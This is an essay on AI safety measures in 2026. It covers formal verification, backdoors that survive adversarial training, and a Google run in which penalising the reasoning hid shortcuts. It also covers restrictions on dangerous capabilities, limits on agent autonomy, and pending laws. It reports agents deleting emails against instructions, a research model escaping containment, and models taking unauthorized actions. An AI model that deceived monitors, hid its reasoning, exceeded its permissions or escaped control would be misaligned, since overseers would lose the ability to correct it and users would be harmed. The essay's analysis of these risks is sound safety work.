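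The guarantees are narrower than "123 secure libraries" might suggest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 test entry points, so they might not cover a program that uses the same library in another way. Inputs have to be smaller than 64 megabytes, and the test programs do only one thing at a time. The proofs also rely on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, so they could fail to apply if the real machine behaves differently. Even a library that never crashes could give wrong results, such as turning every photograph upside down.

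Other researchers are already removing one of these limits. Far more real systems use x86 processors than RISC-V ones, but x86 instructions are harder to model. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a machine-checked proof that covers a Linux process running an x86 program from start to finish. Like Anthropic's proofs, it applies to the compiled code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

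As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the right specification, meaning the exact statement of what a program should do. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude Opus 5.5 write mathematical models of one of the company's software kits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, agree that the bugs were real but note that finding bugs this way doesn't establish that the code is correct.

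A neural network is a program, but nobody knows how to write a specification for "runs the power station sensibly" or "doesn't harm people", which is a serious obstacle to proving that an AI is safe. Dung and Mai note that even a mathematical guarantee could rest on too narrow a definition of safety. For now, proofs are more useful for the ordinary software around an AI, such as the test environment that confines it or the program that checks its permissions.

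### When competence is the danger

Most robustness and reliability work treats mistakes as the problem. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue that fixing mistakes can conflict with preventing a takeover. They distinguish harms caused by incompetence from those caused by misdirected competence, in which an AI is good at pursuing the wrong thing. A policing tool that learns biased patterns from its data may cause the first kind of harm, while a takeover would always be the second kind.

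Reducing hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact, would cut misinformation. But a model with more accurate beliefs might also understand its own situation better, including whether someone is testing it. If it had a goal to hide, it could then deceive its overseers more effectively or sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

A simpler reason for concern is that longer tasks give an AI more chances to make a mistake, and this applies to takeover plans too. If a single mistake would expose such a plan, making an AI more reliable also removes much of people's protection against takeover.

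Training on hostile inputs can backfire too. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a backdoor, so that they behaved badly only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Standard safety training, including adversarial training, sometimes failed to remove the bad behavior. Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training could even teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved better on the researchers' tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

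Jha and colleagues partly accept the objection that these aims mostly converge in practice. Filtering harmful material out of training data may serve several aims with little loss of usefulness in the model. Outside evaluations could help against AI that works against people, backdoors planted by dishonest developers, and the careless release of systems that are capable in a few areas but unreliable. But an evaluator may check the wrong property, such as demographic bias when the concern is whether a model can copy itself. Jha and colleagues say that anyone who thinks the aims broadly agree should give a positive argument for it, and that they have found none in the published literature.

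Their own argument is also incomplete, because it shows that the aims can conflict but not how often they do or how much it matters. They propose experiments that would help, such as measuring whether methods that reduce hallucination also make models better at scheming. The answer may vary a lot by method. Learning to check citations may not make a model better at scheming, but learning to tell tests from real use almost certainly does.

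### Telling safety from ability

Researchers were already worried that some safety work was really capability work under another name. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues published *Safetywashing*, which examined safety benchmarks. For each of many models, they combined the results of ability tests into one capability score, then checked how closely scores on the safety benchmarks correlated with it.

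"Safetywashing", a 2024 paper, found that scores on several AI safety benchmarks closely followed models' general ability. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general ability. A company could therefore report progress on such a benchmark just by training a larger model. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, didn't improve with ability in the same way. The paper recommended that safety work focus on properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

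Ren and several of the same colleagues followed this advice in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). To measure honesty separately from accuracy, they first found out what a model believed and then pressured it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

*Safetywashing* is a good guide to where charitable money adds something, but it doesn't reliably show which faults are dangerous. An agent with false beliefs about a reactor could cause a meltdown, even though companies would probably have improved its accuracy without charitable funding. If Jha and colleagues are right, funding general ability in the name of safety may do harm as well as waste money, because it could bring a capable AI with bad goals closer.

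### Google's accidental experiment

Google found by accident that training away the visible signs of a fault can leave the fault in place. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

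If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions are a fair guide to their number, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. Those mentioned in the written reasoning fell from 89 to 80, while those left out rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone relying on the written reasoning would therefore have thought that cheating had fallen slightly.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. The runs were small, so the exact numbers may not apply to full-sized models. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

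Jha and colleagues had warned about this kind of training, citing earlier OpenAI research in which such training led a model to hide its intentions. The training is harmful whichever danger comes first. A company with an unreliable agent loses a warning that the agent hasn't done the work, and people worried about superintelligence lose one of their few ways to notice scheming.

Some models may be able to leave things out of their written reasoning even without a training accident. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for it didn't exist yet.

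### What helps in both cases

Proofs about the software that surrounds an AI are probably the best example. A test environment without exploitable bugs would stop an agent that leaves by mistake, an attacker trying to break in, and a scheming AI trying to escape. It would also keep working if the AI inside changed completely, so Wentworth's doubt that current methods will carry over to later systems applies less to it than to most trained behavior. A superintelligence might still persuade someone to let it out, or exploit something about the hardware that the proof doesn't model. But it would have fewer ways to escape, and the people guarding it would have a better idea of which ones to watch.

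Protection against prompt injection is also useful in both cases, especially for monitors. An AI that monitors another AI has to read what that AI writes. If hidden instructions can control the monitor, both an outside attacker and the monitored AI can get past it.

Three other measures help against both accidents and plots: safeguards with different weaknesses, tests of honesty that don't simply measure ability, and rules against training on the evidence that monitors use. Outside evaluation helps if the evaluators say which danger they are testing for.

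The benefit is less certain for work that makes agents steadier over long tasks, improves their memory or reduces their errors in general. Fewer errors would mean less slop from an AI that is honestly trying to help with alignment research, but would also make an AI with a hidden goal more likely to succeed. Greenblatt's advice to concentrate on work that is hard to check applies here too, and a charitable funder can usually leave the rest to companies.

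## Restricting narrow dangerous capabilities

Companies and governments designed most restrictions on AI skills such as hacking and pathogen design with terrorists and criminals in mind, but an AI that lacks these skills also can't misuse them on its own. A myopic agent might be willing to wreck a rival's network to improve this week's figures, but it can't if it doesn't know how to hack.

### Where each restriction acts

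Developers can filter the training data to remove documents that teach a dangerous skill. After training, they can teach the model to refuse certain requests and add filters that block dangerous questions and answers. They can offer the model only to vetted users, such as security companies, or delay its release while defenders prepare. Other checks apply outside the model. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and check who is buying it.

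Only some of these measures limit what an AI does on its own initiative:

| Restriction | What it limits | Does it also restrain the AI itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | What the model knows | Yes, unless the model can look up what it is missing |
| Refusals and filters | What users can get from the model | Only if they also cover steps the agent chooses for itself |
| Vetted access | Who can use the model | No, because a vetted user's agent can still go wrong |
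| Delayed release | When the public can use the model | No, because the company's own staff keep using it |
| Screening DNA orders | What anyone can buy | Yes, if the supplier screens its orders |

Rules about who may use a model wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because the models that carried it out were still in testing at OpenAI. Removing advanced hacking skills might not have prevented many of that summer's other break-ins. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. An agent running a power station could cause a meltdown without any dangerous skill, because it already has the controls. Restrictions therefore do more to prevent deliberate misuse than to prevent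 accidents.

### Filtering the training data

Refusal training is a weak safeguard for a model that people can download and train further. It mostly leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, and attackers can usually undo it with a few hundred more training steps. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model resists such attacks longer if it never learned the dangerous material.

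The researchers filtered the training data in two stages. First, a simple program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. More than 90 percent of documents were not flagged and needed no further check. A small language model then selected which flagged documents to remove. This second stage used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training documents.

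Several models trained from scratch on the filtered data knew much less about the targeted biology but did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand.

The protection failed when someone gave a filtered model the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful topic, helped with this. But none of the defenses O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. An agent with web access might therefore recover much of what the filter removed.

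The models were also small, and even the unfiltered one answered only about half the questions correctly on a four-choice biology test, where random guessing would get a quarter right. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it did learn. Filtering out hacking skills would probably do more harm to a model's useful abilities, because finding a security flaw takes much of the same knowledge as writing good software.

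### What novices did in a laboratory

The best direct evidence about biological misuse comes from a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters turned off. The participants worked alone, without written procedures, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

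The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Only nine people succeeded, so the trial couldn't measure AI's effect precisely. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

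The study found signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

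The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Those with AI found the AI less helpful at the end than near the beginning.

AI helped novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The contrast suggests that practical skill and materials remain obstacles. They also limit an AI acting alone, since it can't do laboratory work without robots or people.

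The trial is weaker evidence about present risks than about those of mid-2025, because companies had released stronger models by the time its results came out, six months after the laboratory work ended. It also tested novices, so it provides little evidence about Transformer's example of a malicious expert who needs help with a new weapon.

Companies can't run an eight-week trial for every model, so they set thresholds and add safeguards when a model might have crossed one. In 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. Anthropic now has one threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached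 the lower threshold.

In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability. This is a serious weakness if abilities improve unevenly, because a model could remain poor at most laboratory planning and still become very good at the one step that had been holding an expert back.

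### The PHP flaws

The evidence on hacking is more recent, and the attacks are already happening. The programming language PHP powers some 70 percent of websites. In 2024 researchers found several bugs in it but couldn't turn them into attacks, so nobody fixed them. The security company Calif then used AI to develop attacks that worked (Whittaker 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*).

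Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find the first of two critical flaws in August 2026, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. An attacker could use the flaws to run code, without logging in, on almost any server that uses PHP. A Google team found the flaws independently a few weeks later. Calif said it had used only generally available models and that its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than its choice of model.

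PHP's maintainers shared the fixes privately with large web hosts before releasing them publicly on October 21. This largely worked, and the wave of mass attacks that Whittaker had expected didn't come. But *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to use the flaws before the fixes came out. Those attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

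The restriction that helped here was temporary and applied to the details of two bugs. A model that couldn't find security flaws would have been no use to attackers, but it also wouldn't have helped Calif find these. The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, and someone else might have found them first.

### Does AI favor defenders?

Barak argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Software companies neglect security partly because programmers' time is expensive and new features earn more than bug fixes. If AI makes programming almost free, companies can do both. Hospitals and city halls often can't afford security staff, but an AI agent could install their updates and watch their networks all day. Barak therefore thinks giving defenders access to AI deserves at least as much attention as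 keeping it from attackers.

In biology, he is less sure which side has the advantage, and he sees refusals mainly as a way to "buy time" for better DNA screening, early outbreak detection, faster vaccines and protective equipment.

Barak also thinks monitoring can deter people whom refusals wouldn't. A North Korean intelligence officer may as well try an American model if he risks only a refusal, but he may stay away if he risks exposing the whole operation. Monitoring works only on models that a company runs itself, because nobody monitors a copy an attacker has downloaded.

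Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave the main reply in September, arguing that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success or failure because a break-in either works or doesn't. Defensive work has no such clear signal. It is also done on systems in use, so a bad update can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Someone has to weigh each action and answer for it, which slows defenders down.

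At the time, software companies were fixing flaws at record rates, and attacks hadn't risen comparably. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were taking software built to test a client's defenses and running it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They reportedly used one such program, Artex, to attack the European Commission in October.

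The AI agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without them, but they didn't exploit any new kinds of weakness. The NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though that could change if developers design these tools to be stealthier.

These attacks show that wide access isn't enough on its own, though they don't refute Barak, who expected that attackers might adopt AI sooner than defenders. A hospital can have access to the same cheap models as the criminals attacking it but have nobody who knows how to set them up. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidized access for defenders who lack resources, but many of them will also need practical help.

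The attacks are weak evidence for restricting the best commercial models too, since many attackers used open models. Stopping illegal resellers would be more useful. The case for restriction may strengthen as the best models improve. On December 1 the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, even though the testers hadn't planted a flaw for them to find.

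### How long a restriction can last

Restricting a company's model doesn't keep a skill from people who can download another model that has it. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models overall. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

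Suppose a company finishes a model in January that can find flaws in hospital software, and offers it only to vetted defenders. If the cybersecurity gap stays the same, criminals will be able to download an equally skilled model in July or August. Hospitals will have enough time if they can install the fixes in three months. If they have to replace old equipment, which takes two years, the restriction only postpones the attacks.

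Defenders may keep an advantage after July, because by then they could have a better model than the one criminals can download. But this helps only if they use it, since an attacker doesn't need the best model to break into a system that nobody has updated.

Restrictions could last longer if the developers of open models also filtered dangerous material out of their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering takes little compute, but a single strong open model trained without it could make the dangerous skill available to everyone. Nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them. The US government also can't require Chinese companies to filter.

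DNA screening doesn't depend on this gap, because it works the same way whichever model a buyer has used. But a buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, and a new pathogen may not resemble anything on the list. Better screening is still one of the more durable restrictions, and it would also catch an order placed by an AI agent.

### The American release framework

In 2026 the US government began deciding when companies could release some of their most powerful models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. As Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it told national security agencies to build a classified test of AI hacking ability and design a framework under which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that developers would give the government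 access for up to 30 days before release. This section of the order expressly could not be used to require licenses.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the controls as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, but in practice the whole public lost access. Anthropic restored the models on July 1, according to Lawfare.

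On June 26 OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said this shouldn't become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad release on July 8. It reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that one president can control releases in secret. The administration could, for example, give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. The think tank wants Congress to require public disclosure of any restriction and let companies challenge it in court.

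The legal basis is also in doubt. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog finds export law poorly suited to withdrawing a model, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have covered model weights. Just Security argues that mandatory licensing would need either existing legal authority, which the order didn't invoke, or a new law.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but not in this way. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* views the order more favorably, because a government test that can identify dangerous models would be a good basis for mandatory rules later.

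Testing for a dangerous skill before release seems much better than withdrawing a model that people already depend on. But a long delay could also do harm. In the PHP case, GPT-5.6 Sol helped find the first flaw only weeks after the government allowed the broad release of GPT-5.6. A longer restriction might have delayed that discovery unless the vetted group included companies like Calif.

Restricting the best models to companies and government agencies also does little to prevent accidents inside those organizations. Barak considers their uses of AI the most sensitive, and thinks failures are more likely to go unnoticed in a closed setting than when millions of people use a model.

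### Skills that nobody can list

All these methods except delayed release and vetted access require someone to name the dangerous skill first, and even those two usually depend on a test for it. People can name and test for skills like pathogen design and hacking because they already know how both can cause harm. A superintelligence could find dangerous methods that nobody has thought of. In 1930, even a careful committee listing the most dangerous topics in physics would have left out nuclear fission, because nobody discovered it until 1938.

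Filtering would also be less effective. A system that far surpasses the best scientists could probably use the general science its developers left in to rediscover much of what they removed. If they removed that too, the system would no longer be superintelligent. DNA screening might close off one route to a weapon, but a superintelligence would have many others to try.

The ability to do AI research, however, is one dangerous skill that is easy to identify. Restricting it could delay superintelligence and would limit the runaway self-improvement that worries people who put superintelligence first. The leading companies want to develop this skill more than any other, so they are unlikely to give it up without a law or agreement that also binds their competitors.

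## Limits on what agents may do alone

Limits on autonomy can stop an agent from misusing controls that its operators have given it, which removing dangerous skills doesn't do. The limits can work whether the agent has lost track of its task, misread an instruction or learned a bad goal, as long as something other than the agent enforces them.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for machines that people operate remotely under the sea. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use five levels, based on the role that the user keeps. For an agent that tidies an inbox, the levels might look like this:

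| Level | User's role | How the inbox gets tidied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user sorts the messages and asks for help with some of them |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks what the user prefers |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before a consequential step, such as deleting messages |
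| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that autonomy doesn't have to rise with ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every step. A simple program that does sums all day without supervision has a lot of autonomy, but can't do much harm because it has no other tools.

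Their scale has no separate level for delegation, whereas *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reserves its top level for agents that can pass some of their authority to other agents. The distinction matters because one click of approval could set a hundred agents to work.

### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At higher levels, it chooses which tools to use and when to continue. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code beyond any limits people set in advance. Below that level, developers decide which functions exist, so they can leave out any that contact strangers, but a fully autonomous agent could write such a function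 itself.

The researchers considered how autonomy affects 14 values, drawing on earlier research, product marketing and news reports. More autonomy only added risk for nine of them, including safety and privacy, but could also bring benefits for the other five, such as efficiency. One of their main worries is that steps that each look safe can combine to cause harm. They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

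Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, which seems too strong. Feng and colleagues describe cases where it might be justified, such as when the information is so complicated that a user's corrections would make the result worse, or when the agent works in a closed environment. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is also qualitative, so it doesn't establish how quickly accidents increase from one level of autonomy to the next.

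The paper's proposal is more moderate than its title suggests, because it allows agents that leave people some control. Today's coding agents write and run new code all the time, so whether they count as fully autonomous depends on the limits around them. In practice, the proposal would require every agent to have limits it can't remove.

### Five limits

Suppose a small company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The first limit is least access, which means the agent gets only the permissions its job requires. It can read invoices and prepare payments, but it can't open the payroll or change a supplier's bank details. The bank's software enforces this limit, so it holds even if the agent fails to follow it.

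A person should approve any action that the company can't undo. The company can delete a draft payment, but it may never recover money sent to the wrong account. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may not reliably recognize which actions are consequential, so the company should list them in advance where it can.

Spending and time caps limit the damage from mistakes that nobody notices. If an agent can spend $2,000 a day and an accountant checks once a week, the company can lose at most $14,000 between checks. A hundred agents with the same cap could lose $1.4 million, so the company also needs a cap on total spending. A time cap might end each run after an hour unless someone extends the run.

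Isolation cuts the agent off from systems it doesn't need. The payment agent has to reach the bank, but it may not need the rest of the internet, where it could leak data or encounter a prompt injection.

The company also needs a way to stop the agent without its cooperation. If the agent ignores a message telling it to stop, cancelling its bank login would still prevent further payments.

### The deleted emails

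Summer Yue, the alignment director at Meta, set one of these limits, but only as an instruction to her agent. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but when she connected it to her larger main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails.

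The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails. But Yue's own post, which Fortune (2026) quotes, describes watching the agent "speedrun deleting your inbox". She couldn't stop it from her phone.

Yue thought the size of the inbox was the problem. A language model can take in a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, the software compresses the earlier text, a step called context compaction. Yue said the agent lost her instruction during this step. She had also deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying she might have missed one.

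The most important missing limit was an approval step outside the model. Yue's instruction was part of the text that the software compressed, so the agent could lose it. If the email account had let the agent read messages but not delete them, losing the instruction would have done no harm. A cap of ten deletions would have saved at least 190 emails. Yue had asked for something like level 4 on the scale of Feng and colleagues, but in effect she got level 5, with no way to stop the agent remotely.

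### How people use their control

Yue wanted to approve each deletion, but many users give up that kind of control. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. New users let it run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40 percent.

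Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it stops. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, though the typical turn lasted 45 seconds. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it.

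Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. It therefore opposes laws that would require a person to approve every action. This makes sense for software, where people can usually test a change and undo it, but less sense for an email that the agent has already sent.

One compromise may be to require human approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that these made up only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its public platform. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 actions would need about 8 approvals instead of 1,000. The estimate comes from one company, though, and Claude classified the actions. Anthropic also estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 percent of actions, but warned that Claude tends to overestimate human involvement.

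People may not read agents' requests for approval. Users approve 93 percent of them, according to Resilient Cyber, and an Anthropic experiment suggests that they often approve dangerous ones. The company replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command while 1,053 paid testers were working. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, Willison (2026) reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, would have blocked 89 percent of these commands.

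Adding a person to auto mode might not help much. If the person caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands that auto mode misses, the two together would still miss about 9.5 percent, compared with 11 percent for auto mode alone. Someone who saw eight requests a day might read them more carefully than someone who saw hundreds, but the experiment didn't test this.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans on August 14, so its February data describe a product that asked for approval more often. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but wants more independent evidence that it is safe. He prefers the least-access approach of running agents without data or tools that could cause harm.

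### What the laboratories changed

AI companies found similar weaknesses in their own limits in 2026. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model trained to work on problems for long periods. Its persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. Staff saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused their access.

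After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced stricter rules in August. Its monitoring tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. If staff couldn't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, they had to pause the run, according to Fortune (2026).

On September 20 a research model reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to block it. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports. The alert came well within the time the August rules allowed, but the run lasted far longer than the rules were meant to permit.

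OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. It then added blocks in two independent layers, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned to start a new run instead.

In November OpenAI published broader rules for its most advanced models. The company now trains them without an internet connection, and a central system called Control Room can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Control Room acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop into their own program. If Control Room fails, the output also stops.

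This stop is much better than the one that failed in September, but the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something triggers it. With the same delays as in September, detecting the problem and getting a person's attention could still take 18 minutes. That would be soon enough for many accidents, but too late to recall an email or prevent a quick break-in.

OpenAI also relies less on isolation once its own staff start using a model for real work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so OpenAI depends more on monitoring and on the model behaving well. According to 日本時事新聞, the company learned from the Hugging Face attack that isolation alone couldn't contain a highly capable model.

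Southern reports that Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations in October, after Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In August, Anthropic had found several misconfigured test environments that models had made use of without compromising any outside systems. Without live access, the company depends less on staff configuring every test correctly.

### What limits cost

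Limits make agents less useful. If an agent needs approval 20 times during a job and its user takes 15 minutes to answer each time, the job takes five hours longer. A model trained offline also can't practice on the live websites customers will want it to use.

Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI's new monitoring needs about 20 percent more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Kendiukhov imagined a company dropping a safety technique to save 2 percent. OpenAI has accepted an overhead ten times as large, though only after a serious incident.

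Competition makes companies less willing to limit their agents, because a company that loosens its limits can offer a faster agent. In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Two weeks later, it had paused some training too (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Neither company stopped all development.

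*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival companies, but that agreement may be difficult. A pause could also be legally risky, as TechSpot reports that industry calls to slow down have already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

Companies don't always give in to this pressure. In late September OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Customers want an agent that keeps trying when something goes wrong, but the same persistence can lead it to work around a limit. Companies will keep facing this choice, and a law that applied to all of them would put cautious companies at less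 of a disadvantage.

### What the law would require

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would affect agents, as does the European Union's AI Act, which is already in force:

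| Measure | Main difference | Likely effect on agents |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | No federal requirement for approvals, caps or a working stop |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Could keep an unsafe agent off the market |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for unintended actions that harm others | Developers could have to pay if an agent attacked another company |
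| EU AI Act | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers | Could punish poor containment, if the law covers research |

The MONITOR Act, like the current US release framework, focuses on release, so it would miss models still in testing, like those that attacked Hugging Face. Evaluators inside the company testing them might have noticed the weak containment earlier.

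The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would leave companies free to choose their own limits, which avoids Anthropic's objection to requiring approval for every action. But liability is a weak deterrent against a disaster that would cost more than the company could pay. The draft would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so they wouldn't apply until mid-2028 even if Congress passed it immediately.

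The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers the tests from which agents escaped. If they are right, the law is weakest for testing, where some of the most serious incidents have happened.

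The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure, are closer to a limit on autonomy. They require that a person be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. But in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these rules.

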